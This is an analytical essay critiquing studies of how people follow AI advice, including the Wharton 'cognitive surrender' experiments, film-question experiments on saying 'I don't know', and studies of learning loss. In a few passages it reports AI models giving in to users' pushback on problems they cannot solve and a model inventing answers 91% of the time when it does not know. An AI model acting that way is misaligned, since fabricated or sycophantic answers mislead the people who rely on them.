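Sampling error matters more. The paper's standard errors give a range of about 18 to 36 points for the drop. The drop is also a net figure, so if a bad explanation made some people notice the trap and correct themselves, more than 27 in 100 must have gone from right to wrong.

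Even so, all of the other 53 may have pasted in the puzzle and typed out the reply without thinking. A student who copies a neighbour's wrong answer has copied it even if they would have got the question wrong alone. The calculation estimates how much harm the chatbot did, and people can fail to check an answer without being harmed by it.

Some of the 27 may have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. Other experiments suggest that people respond to an AI's arguments as well as its answers. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some students only the AI's answer and let others discuss the question with it. The discussions were much more persuasive. If people simply adopted whatever answer an AI gave, the arguments should have added little.

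*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded people's own choices before showing them an AI's suggestion. When the two disagreed, people switched 42.9% of the time, and a written explanation raised the odds of switching about 6.5-fold compared with no explanation. People who spent longer on their second decision tended to switch more often, though this link was not statistically reliable. If people switched mainly to avoid thinking, we would expect those who switched to have spent less time deciding.

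### The 73.2% that the paper counts as surrender

Shaw and Nave pooled the trials on which someone consulted a faulty chatbot and classified 73.2% of them as cognitive surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer. They classified 19.7% as cognitive offloading, because the person answered correctly. The remaining 7.1% were failed overrides, in which the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

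These labels describe mental processes, but the data contain only answers. A person in the surrender group might have copied without reading, taken the chatbot's reply as confirmation of a first guess, or tried to check it and made the mistake the puzzle is designed to produce. Only the first clearly fits the paper's description of surrender, in which "deliberation does not take place".

The offloading label is odder, because someone who reads "24 days", rejects it and works out 47 has handed no work to the chatbot, which contributed only a wrong answer. The paper's own table of routes lists overriding System 3 under recursive or hybrid routes, not under offloading. Someone who already knew the puzzle and opened the chatbot out of curiosity would also count as offloading.

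Real offloading, in which people ask for help, check it and use it, would mostly end with a right answer if the chatbot was accurate. The classification leaves those trials out because a person who checked a right answer and a person who didn't would both type 47. The ratio of 73.2 to 19.7 therefore doesn't show how often people surrender compared with how often they offload. Even if the distinction between the two is sharp, final answers are a poor way to draw it. Shimabukuro criticizes much of the paper but calls the distinction "conceptually sharp and empirically operationalizable" and cites the ratio of nearly four to one as a sign that people prefer the easiest path.

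The results for time pressure show how ignoring failed overrides can mislead. With 30 seconds per puzzle, the share of correct overrides fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, and that of failed overrides rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. In total, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer in about 20% of consultations with the time limit and about 24% without it. They were almost as willing to reject it, but much less likely to find the right answer in the time left. Shaw and Nave nevertheless report that time pressure "increased cognitive surrender", with an odds ratio of 3.19. The ratio is that large because it compares copied answers with correct overrides and leaves out failed ones.

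Comparing the two follow rates from the first experiment gives a better idea of how much people checked the chatbot's answers. They followed 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones. If people checked well enough on some consultations to accept a right answer and reject a wrong one, and on the rest their response did not depend on whether the chatbot was right, then they checked effectively on about 13% of consultations, the difference between the two rates.

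Similar people without a chatbot solved 46% of these puzzles, while scrutiny made a difference on only 13% of consultations. That gap is a reasonable argument that many people who consulted the chatbot weren't trying very hard. But the other 87% of consultations include both people who never checked and people who checked and failed, and the published figures don't show how many did each.

### Measuring the checking itself

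Researchers can observe checking more directly in several ways. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews earlier studies and records separately whether each examined scepticism, verification or reliance. One study measured how often people disagreed with incorrect AI suggestions about nutrition, which the review counts as evidence on scepticism and reliance but not on verification. Another recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected an AI's text, which the review counts as evidence on verification. By this standard, the Wharton follow rate measures reliance.

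Timing is the easiest measure to add. *Is That Clear?* (2026) measured how long people spent reviewing an AI's response, from when it arrived until they confirmed they had read it. It separately recorded whether they chose to use the response unchanged. Of the 540 responses, 360 violated a constraint, so the researchers could distinguish people who accepted a flawed response quickly from those who accepted it after a long review. The confirmation button stayed locked for the first 20 seconds, so the timings can't identify people who were ready to accept a response sooner.

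Shaw and Nave's methods section mentions an analysis of response times, but the main text reports no results from it. If people copied a wrong answer within a few seconds of its appearing, that would be much stronger evidence of surrender than the answer alone.

A very short response time can rule out careful checking, but a long one doesn't prove that anyone checked. Stupple (2017) examined the response times of 391 people on the standard three-question CRT and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. People can spend a minute on a puzzle and still fall for the trap, or see through it at once.

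Chat logs can show what people were thinking before they asked a chatbot for help. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) used time stamps to separate the time people spent writing prompts, waiting for the AI and working after its final response. The prompts also showed that some people who had to summarise a satirical article about airline rules wrote their own short summary and asked the AI to expand it, so they had done most of the work before the AI replied. In the Wharton experiments, a participant who pasted in the lily pad problem and one who typed "I think it's 47, is that right?" would both count as having consulted the chatbot.

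Logs of edited answers are better still, because they can record a change of mind. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) recorded the chats and answer edits of people doing assignments in Python and game theory. One game theory participant entered the correct answer, then replaced it with a wrong one the AI suggested. We can tell that the AI caused this mistake without estimating what the person would have done alone.

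Researchers can get the same information from everyone by asking for an answer before giving advice, as Jones and colleagues did. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the comparison of West Point cadets with the public, added another precaution. People identified aircraft from the shapes of their wings and tails, and the researchers counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice by comparing the picture with a guide. Anyone who accepted wrong advice in those rounds could have caught the error.

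However, asking people for an answer first makes them think about the problem before they see any advice, and surrender is supposed to mean skipping that step. A study designed this way can show that an AI's advice led people to abandon a correct answer, but not how many would otherwise never have formed an answer of their own. The best test would probably assign some people to answer first and let others ask the AI immediately, with time stamps and chat logs for both groups.

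A repeat of the Wharton experiments could include all of this. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and Shaw and Nave do not appear to have published a reply to Shimabukuro's critique. Related experiments support the general finding that people often follow wrong AI advice, but they use different tasks and measures.

### When copying is the sensible choice

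Even perfect evidence that people don't check AI answers would not show whether they should. Marcoccia and colleagues call this a central obstacle to research on reliance. Following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to tell a loss of judgment from an efficient division of labour.

In the first Wharton experiment, access to the chatbot would have raised accuracy if the chatbot had been right on more than about 36% of the puzzles (14.3 / 39.5 = 0.36).

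A stronger case for deference is that if the chatbot had been right on more than about 72% of the puzzles, these participants would have scored higher by copying every answer than by using their own judgment. After consulting it, they were right about 92.7% of the time when it was right and, by the estimate above, 18.7% of the time when it was wrong. If it is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, their accuracy is 92.7*q* + 18.7(1 − *q*) per cent, while copying every answer gives 100*q* per cent. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.72. Above that, they would reject more right answers than they would correct wrong ones.

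Checking also takes time. Suppose that a chatbot is right 99 times out of 100, that checking an answer takes one minute, and that a check exposes an error 46% of the time, the rate at which people solve these puzzles alone. A hundred minutes of checking would catch 0.46 errors on average, so catching one error would take more than three and a half hours. If the chatbot were wrong half the time, it would take about four minutes. Checking everything a very reliable chatbot says is therefore probably a waste of time, unless a single mistake would do more harm than losing those hours.

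Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a better system can be optimal. Wharton Executive Education was less careful when it publicised the results, writing that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But it also reported in the same passage that accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right, and most of that gain came from deference too.

Deference is arguably rational only if people have grounds for it. The participants probably had some from their experience of chatbots in general, although they had no information about how reliable this particular one was. An experiment that shows what happens when a trusted source fails can't show that people were foolish to trust it.

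The same difficulty affects the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues chose because their chatbot almost always got them wrong. They argue that following such advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants had no way of knowing the chatbot was unreliable, and delegation can be sensible given the evidence a person has, even when it turns out badly. The design does rule out good advice as an explanation for the results.

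A better objection is that answers to this kind of problem are easy to check. Checking the lily pad answer takes seconds and is much easier than solving the puzzle from scratch, so even a small chance of error can justify it. But people in the first experiment earned nothing extra for a right answer, so they had little selfish reason to spend even those few seconds. Shimabukuro complains that the theory doesn't specify when surrender is rational. A condition like the one from Holstein and colleagues, which weighs an AI's reliability against effort and stakes, would help fill that gap.

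Accepting an answer without scrutiny can be rational and still count as surrender. But much of the alarm about the 80% figure depends on treating this behaviour as a failure, and the experiment doesn't show that it was one.

### Current models and rare errors

Outside the laboratory, chatbots give wrong answers to puzzles like these far less than half the time. *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans* (Dolan, 2024) reported that early language models gave intuitive wrong answers much as people do, while ChatGPT-4 did better than people on cognitive reflection tests.

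Recent models can solve much harder problems, though the results depend heavily on how long they reason. In tests from October 2026, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) gave several models difficult logic puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 69.9% of them in the ordinary setting and 100% with maximum reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 24.4% to 98.1% on the puzzles, and from 0% to 99.4% on systems of linear equations. The bat-and-ball problem is a very easy system of two linear equations.

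The same tests suggest that arguing with a chatbot is an unreliable way to check its answers. When users pushed back, models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, but in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. A user who insists on a wrong hunch may therefore get agreement on a problem the model can't reliably solve, and could mistake this for confirmation.

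Some questions are hard for AI models in ways that more reasoning doesn't fix. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three often answered correctly, but none could answer the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Little of what appears on screen in a film gets written down, so a model trained mostly on text may never have come across the answer. Users can't easily tell which of their own questions have this problem.

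Errors may also be harder to catch as they become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people get worse at noticing a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, and that operators check automated systems less as the systems fail less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Most of this work concerns people monitoring equipment, so it may not apply fully to people reading a chatbot's argument.

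In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, which included feedback, a chatbot argued for a false answer to some students' fifth question. It persuaded 96% of those who had seen it be right about all four earlier questions and 71% of those who had seen it be right about two. The groups had only 24 and 21 students, all of whom were initially unsure about the question. When true answers were also included, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant on this measure.

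If the result holds up, feedback protects people from an AI that is often wrong by teaching them to doubt it, but it also teaches them to trust an AI that is nearly always right. During the first four discussions, the always-right AI's success rate in changing students' minds rose from 80% to 95%. The students' growing trust was a sensible response to the AI's record, but it left them very unlikely to reject its first mistake.

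Rarer errors would still do less damage in total. Using the percentages from Jones and colleagues as a rough guide, an AI that is wrong on 50 of 100 questions and persuades people 71% of the time would lead to about 36 wrong answers, while one that is wrong on a single question and persuades people 96% of the time would lead to about one. That is a large improvement for puzzles, but a single mistake about medication could be very serious, so a person would have good reason to check even an answer that has a 99% chance of being right.

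## Experiments on AI advice and saying "I don't know"

Every puzzle in the Wharton experiments called for an answer, and Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would have preferred not to answer. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues reported five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer. The main outcome was "judgment suspension", the share of questions a person declined to answer.

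### Six questions about films

All participants got the same six questions about details seen on screen. One was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* (a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo), and another was which pet Asenath has in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams* (a cat).

The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it was easy to build into their survey. It got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, Study 1a, participants could press a button that sent the question to the live model and showed a brief reply. About 10% of these requests failed, so the later experiments used three recorded replies per question and showed one at random. For Monica's vehicle, the replies named a 2007 Fiat 500, a 1960 Fiat 600 Multipla and an Alfa Romeo driven by "Monica, played by Monica Bellucci". Paola Cortellesi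 plays Monica, so anyone who had seen the film had good reason to doubt the third reply.

Two of the researchers sorted the answers by hand. They counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as suspended judgment. They counted any attempt as an answer, even a hesitant "green?" or "Fiat 500, but I'm only going by the AI".

The recorded advice was almost always wrong, but one of the three replies about a cartoon turtle said that it was green, which the researchers' answer key accepts. A person who copied every reply would therefore have got about 6% of the questions right on average (1 in 18). Someone who also shortened "white uniforms with dark blue trim" to "white" on the question about the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* would have got 11% right, because the key accepts "white".

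### What happened in each experiment

Studies 1a and 1b compared people who could ask the AI with people who had no AI. Studies 2, 3 and 4 added payments for half the participants, who gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, people also rated their confidence after each question. Study 3 dropped that rating and added a reminder of the payment rule to every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's reply appeared automatically.

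| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people), live AI | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| Study 1b (310), recorded replies | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Study 2 (812), no money | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Study 3 (843), no money | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
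| Study 4 (853), AI unasked, no money | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Study 4, AI unasked, money at stake | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

The accuracy percentages are out of all six questions, including those people declined to answer. In every comparison, people with AI declined far less often and got fewer questions right than people without it. When no money was at stake, they scored about as well as they would have by copying every AI answer.

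### Where the press figures come from

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All these figures are in the paper, but they describe different groups of people.

The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% comes from Study 1b alone, which had the largest drop of the five experiments. The accuracy figures (27.5% and 9.2%) combine the groups in Studies 2, 3 and 4 that had no money at stake. The confidence figures (29.6 and 75.9 on a 100-point scale) come from Study 2, the only experiment that measured confidence. Confidence more than doubled in that experiment, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%, not from 44% to 3%.

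The Next Web also reported that money raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8%, but the 8% is from Study 3, where the share started at 2%. None of this changes the overall result, but a drop of 30 percentage points would be more typical than one of 41. With money at stake, confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5, which is presumably why the abstract says it "nearly doubled".

The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, gives the same figures and classifies the study as a case of direct harm. That classification is odd for an experiment in which researchers looked for questions their AI would get wrong.

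### What a test without "I don't know" misses

Psychologists studied the decision not to answer a question long before chatbots existed. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. The witness has recalled only 60% of them, but everything in the report is true. If the witness adds a fourth person who wasn't there, recall is still 60%, but only 75% of the report is true. A test that counts only right answers would give both reports the same score.

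The same reasoning applies to Study 3. Without AI or money at stake, people gave about 28 right answers and 41 wrong ones for every 100 questions, and declined to answer 32. With AI, they gave about 11 right answers and 88 wrong ones, and declined to answer 2. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, on balance 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. The Wharton measure of accuracy would have detected only the 17.

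People who answer more questions usually get more right as well as more wrong. Here they answered more and got fewer right, so some must have replaced a correct answer with the AI's.

"I don't know" is not a very stable measure, though. Groups without AI or money declined to answer the same six questions between 17% and 44% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence rating in Study 2 encouraged people to guess. Apart from that rating, these groups did almost the same task in Studies 2 and 3, but they declined 17% of the time in Study 2 and 32% in Study 3. If one extra question can nearly halve the rate, the rate probably depends on what people think the researchers want as well as on whether they recognise their own ignorance.

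### Does asking count as admitting ignorance?

An older experiment on internet access had the opposite result. Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge* describes how about 100 people answered general-knowledge questions with and without internet access. With access, they were about 5% more likely to say they did not know. They gave fewer right answers overall, but a higher share of the answers they gave were right.

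The two experiments recorded "I don't know" responses at different points. In the earlier experiment, which Risko describes in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, people first reported whether they knew the answer, and those with internet access who said no then had to look it up. Marcoccia and colleagues let people consult the AI first and recorded only what they typed afterwards.

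People may have pressed the AI button when they would otherwise have answered "I don't know." If so, they weren't refusing to admit ignorance, any more than someone who looks up a capital city before writing it down. In Study 3, people without money at stake consulted the AI on 88% of the questions, presumably including most of the ones they would otherwise have left blank.

This weakens the claim that AI stops people from recognising the limits of their knowledge. To test that claim, researchers would have to ask people whether they know the answer before any advice appears, and again afterwards. The result is still important, because anyone who reads only the final answer can't tell that the person had no idea before asking, and that would be useful to know if the AI is wrong.

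### Advice that nobody requested

In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically with the question, as an AI summary appears above the links in a search engine. There was no button for requesting advice, so people could not admit ignorance by pressing one. When no money was at stake, they declined to answer 1.2% of the questions, compared with 34.5% when there was no AI. The effect therefore occurs even when people don't ask for advice, and feeling committed to an answer they had taken the trouble to request can't explain it.

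The results were close to those of Study 3, where advice was optional. Accuracy fell by 20 points when the advice appeared automatically, compared with 17 in Study 3, but the researchers recruited the two samples separately and the difference could be due to chance. Most people in Study 3 chose to read the advice, so a large difference would have been surprising.

Shaw might not accept Study 4 as a test of cognitive surrender. Shaw told Dolan that researchers who study surrender should give people a working assistant and let them choose whether to use it, instead of presenting a hypothetical AI answer. Only Study 1a comes close to this, and its participants could press a button for one short reply but could not hold a conversation. The requirement makes sense for studying why people turn to AI. It is less useful for studying how they respond once they see an answer, and people now often see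 AI answers they did not ask for. Participants in Study 4 also answered real questions, some of them for money, rather than imagining that they had received advice.

Study 4 also helps explain how money improves accuracy. In Studies 2 and 3, people with money at stake asked for less advice, so they may have done better only because they read fewer wrong answers. In Study 4 nobody could avoid the advice, yet money still raised accuracy from 7.2% to 14.3%, so people must have rejected more of what they read.

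People who half-remembered a film may have trusted their memory more when a mistake would cost them money. This is a more likely explanation than looking up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. People without AI had at least as much reason to look up answers, but money made no difference to their accuracy in Studies 3 and 4.

### How much ten cents changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted in advance that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. The first prediction held only in some conditions. In Study 2, money did not reliably change how often people declined. In Study 3, with a reminder at every question, money raised the rate by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it. In Study 4, money raised the rate by 6 points with AI, while the 5-point rise without AI could be due to chance.

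The second part of the prediction failed in all three experiments, and the researchers conclude that AI and money acted largely independently. That conclusion depends on measuring the effects in percentage points. In Study 3, money multiplied the odds of declining to answer by about 4.9 among people with AI and by about 1.5 among people without it. The ratio is larger for people with AI because their rate of declining started so close to zero.

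On either measure, people with AI remained far below people without it. With money at stake, they declined to answer about 19 points less often in Study 2, 33 points less often in Study 3 and 32 points less often in Study 4. These gaps are about as large as those without money. Similarly, in Wharton's third experiment, payment and feedback made people reject more wrong AI answers, but those answers still did damage.

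The payment rule also gives a measure of that damage. Under it, people in Study 3 would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The loss from following the AI was large compared with the basic fee for taking part, which was 30 pence.

### Did people lower their threshold or become more confident?

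The paper's abstract suggests that AI may change "the metacognitive threshold at which people decide whether they know enough to answer". Koriat and Goldsmith's model makes this idea precise. A person comes up with their best answer, estimates the chance that it is right, and gives it only if that chance reaches a threshold. What they stand to gain or lose determines where the threshold should be.

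If declining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile on average when

chance of being right > penalty / (reward + penalty).

With a reward and a penalty of 10 cents each, the threshold is 10/20, or 50%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and a person loses nothing by guessing every time.

AI could therefore reduce "I don't know" answers in two ways. It could lower the threshold, so that people answer when they feel less sure, or it could make them feel surer without changing the threshold. In Study 2, AI did make people surer, raising average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake. Only a small part of that rise reflects people with AI declining less often. Even if every "I don't know" in the group without AI had come with a confidence rating of zero, that group's average for the questions it did answer would have been only about 36.

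A rise that large could nearly eliminate "I don't know" even if the threshold stayed the same. Someone whose threshold is 50% will usually decline when 30% sure and answer when 76% sure. To show that the threshold moved, the researchers would have to compare people who felt equally sure and find that those with AI answered more often. Study 2 collected the confidence ratings needed for this comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

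AI may also simply have given people something to write. Many people asked about a pet in a film they have never seen have no answer in mind, and leaving the box blank is easier than inventing one, but the AI supplies a possible answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate several explanations, including trust in the AI, seeing less downside in committing to an answer, and fluent wording that prevents doubt.

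Under the model, the penalty was also too small to be a strong test of people's willingness to decline. With money at stake, people with AI were 73.5% sure on average. If that was their honest estimate, answering would earn them almost 5 cents per question on average, and declining would have been a mistake. With a penalty of 90 cents and a reward of 10, answering would have been worthwhile only for people more than 90% sure, and most people were probably less sure than that. In earlier work that Koriat and Goldsmith summarise, people lost all their winnings if they gave even one wrong answer, and a quarter of them gave no wrong answers. They also gave fewer right answers. It is an open question whether people would become equally careful with an AI's answer in front of them.

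### Whether answering was a mistake

The decision to answer was thus mostly reasonable given how confident people were, but their confidence needs explaining. Without AI advice or monetary incentives, people in Study 2 were right on 27.6% of the questions and gave an average confidence rating of 29.6, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI advice, they were right on 10.0% and gave an average rating of 75.9. This 66-point gap is much wider than any overall gap in the Wharton experiments, but the chatbot in those experiments was right half the time.

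Participants could reasonably have expected much better advice. By the paper's answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six questions right in July 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly got three. People without AI got fewer than two. Copying any of these models would have produced a much higher score than working alone, so the fall from 27% to 9% is specific to the advice that the researchers selected. In ordinary use, AI advice could easily have improved accuracy, even on questions this obscure.

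Participants would probably have said "I don't know" just as rarely with a better model, since they received no feedback and could judge the AI only by how plausible its answers sounded. But most of the answers they gave instead would then have been right, and few people would call that a loss of judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested whether an AI that is usually correct would reduce "I don't know" responses by as much.

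AI models don't reliably decline to answer either. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* reported on tests of an earlier Google model that had the highest accuracy on factual questions of any model tested. When it did not know an answer, it made one up 91% of the time. Users of such a model can reasonably expect a right answer to most questions, but they can't take an answer as evidence that the model knew it.

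Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people should have been more suspicious because the AI's answers often conflicted with their own beliefs, and conflicting evidence normally lowers confidence. They also point out that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Both arguments assume that people had an opinion to start from, but average confidence without AI was under 30, so most people probably had little or no belief for the AI to contradict on most questions.

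The argument is stronger for people who would have answered correctly alone. Without money at stake, people gave 17 to 20 fewer right answers per 100 questions because of the AI. Some of them may have had only a vague memory of white and red shirts, so switching to "blue" on the advice of a usually reliable source would be sensible. Others may have remembered the shirts clearly and given in anyway, which would be much better evidence of surrender. The researchers did not ask for an answer before showing the advice, so the experiments can't show how many people belong in each group.

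## Learning, persistence and skill after relying on AI

The Wharton experiments did not test The Next Web's claim that relying on AI weakens thinking through disuse. Shaw and Nave could still look for an immediate effect in the second and third experiments by comparing people who started with their puzzle without the chatbot to people who reached it after several puzzles with the chatbot.

Other researchers have tested people after a period of AI help, but "decline" can refer to several different results. People may make less effort for a while, fail to learn something they would have learned by working alone, or lose a skill they already had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this loss of skill deskilling and attributes it to sustained disuse. It argues that each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but people still gradually lose the skill as those decisions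 add up.

Only deskilling matches the claim in the press. *Brainrot* (2026) argues for a strong version of that claim, that over-reliance on AI raises the risk of cognitive decline, but some of its evidence is about learning. In one experiment it cites, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software engineers worked with a programming library they didn't know, so they had no skill with it to lose. Those with AI help ended up understanding the library less well than those without it.

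### Ten years of word problems

The largest study of this kind, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), describes its results as cognitive surrender. It analysed records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The publisher McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the five authors, and the fifth has been an intern there.

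The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem about mixtures or travel times into a chatbot and get an answer within seconds. A graph problem requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If students were using AI to skip the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Anything that affected both kinds equally, such as a change in the students or the website, would cancel out.

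The main data cover 3.2 million problem attempts from 2015 to 2025. The table shows how far time on word problems had fallen relative to time on graph problems eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

| | Change in relative time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

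Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the fall doesn't continue an older trend.

These percentages could come from a small share of very short attempts, rather than from every student working about a quarter less. The researchers averaged the logarithm of the time, which gives a lot of weight to such attempts. Suppose a share *p* of college students' attempts took a tenth of the usual time because the student pasted the problem into a chatbot, and nothing else changed. The average logarithm would fall by *p* × ln(10), and the model's estimate of the fall is 11 × 0.0284 = 0.31. Setting the two equal gives *p* = 0.14, so copying on about one attempt in seven would be enough to produce the whole result.

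The researchers then looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges and universities use to decide which mathematics course a new student can start with. Some students take it under supervision at a testing centre and others unsupervised. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6% faster at word problems relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release, while supervised students' relative speed did not change. If students had become quicker at word problems themselves, the supervised students should have sped up too.

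Finally, the researchers checked what students knew. The test normally chooses each question based on earlier answers, but about one question in thirty is an extra one chosen at random, which makes results easier to compare over time. On 6,698 supervised answers to these extra questions, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 50% chance would now have a 43% chance, though the confidence interval is wide, from 36% to just under 50%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student from 50% to 65%.

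### Surrender or copied homework?

Rismanchian and colleagues read this as surrender because the change is concentrated in problems that a chatbot can take over completely, grew as chatbots spread, disappears under supervision, and is largest among students old enough to work alone. They also adopt Shaw and Nave's distinction between surrender and offloading, and count this as surrender because a student who pastes in a whole problem does none of the reasoning. They add that calculators and search engines brought no comparable loss of knowledge, but they can't test that with their data, which begin in 2015.

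AI use is easily the best explanation for the shorter times, but students can use AI without surrendering to it. A student who pastes in a problem to get an assignment over with may never adopt the answer as their own, and may know that they haven't learned the method. Students copied from classmates for the same reason long before chatbots. The researchers point out that the age differences they found match older findings about which students cheat most.

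Shorter times also don't show how carefully students read the chatbot's answers. A student who asks for a hint, understands it and finishes in five minutes instead of eight has saved time without cognitive surrender. The lower scores under supervision suggest that such students weren't typical, but only if AI caused those lower scores.

That link is the weakest part of the study. The students whose study time fell and the students who took the placement test are different groups, so the researchers could not check whether students who copied answers later did worse on the test. The test data begin in the third quarter of 2020 and contain about 300 supervised answers per quarter, four or five for each question. The researchers found no sign that scores on word problems and graph problems were already diverging before ChatGPT, but with so few answers they could have missed a modest trend. Many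 of the students tested in 2024 and 2025 had also been in middle or high school during the pandemic. If disrupted schooling harmed reading more than it harmed work with graphs, scores on word problems would have fallen even without AI.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation predicts both falling scores on supervised tests and rising scores on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have separate causes, with students using AI during unsupervised tests and something else, such as weaker reading, lowering scores on supervised ones.

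AI could also have lowered the scores without affecting how anyone studied. New students usually take the placement test once without supervision, practise on the platform, and then take it again, and the data on knowledge come from the second test. Students who used AI on the first test would have looked better at word problems than they were, so the platform might have offered them less practice on those problems.

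The study is still important because it covers ordinary students over several years, which no experiment does, and its results on study time are hard to explain without AI. Its evidence about knowledge is suggestive, and it concerns mathematics that students may never have learned properly rather than ability they had and lost.

### Fractions after the chatbot disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The researchers released the paper in April 2026 and presented it at a conference in San Francisco in October. Live Science covered it on 26 October under the headline "10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation".

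In the first, people worked through fifteen fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve, and the other had no AI. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

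The second experiment repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension questions instead of fractions. The table shows the results for the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| | Solved, never had AI | Solved, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
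| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading (168) | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, because they wanted participants who could do basic fractions. But people with GPT-5 could pass this check by copying. They also excluded people who failed an attention check. Together, the exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members. The researchers acknowledge this flaw, and their second experiment fixes it by using the test given beforehand to decide whom to exclude. In that experiment, the gap in solved problems is 6 points instead of 17.

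The evidence on persistence is weaker still. The second experiment is the largest, and the better of the two on fractions, but its difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The reading experiment found a reliable but small difference, and it counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. In each experiment in the table, extra skips make up about half of the gap in solved problems, so giving up could explain about that much of it. Wrong answers make up the rest.

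Missed practice could explain many of those wrong answers. The group without AI had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems by hand. In both fraction experiments, the first of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one from the earlier part. People who had asked GPT-5 for the answer, 11/20, had much less reason to remember how to get it. Copying meant they learned less, but this doesn't show that ten minutes with AI damaged an ability they had at the start.

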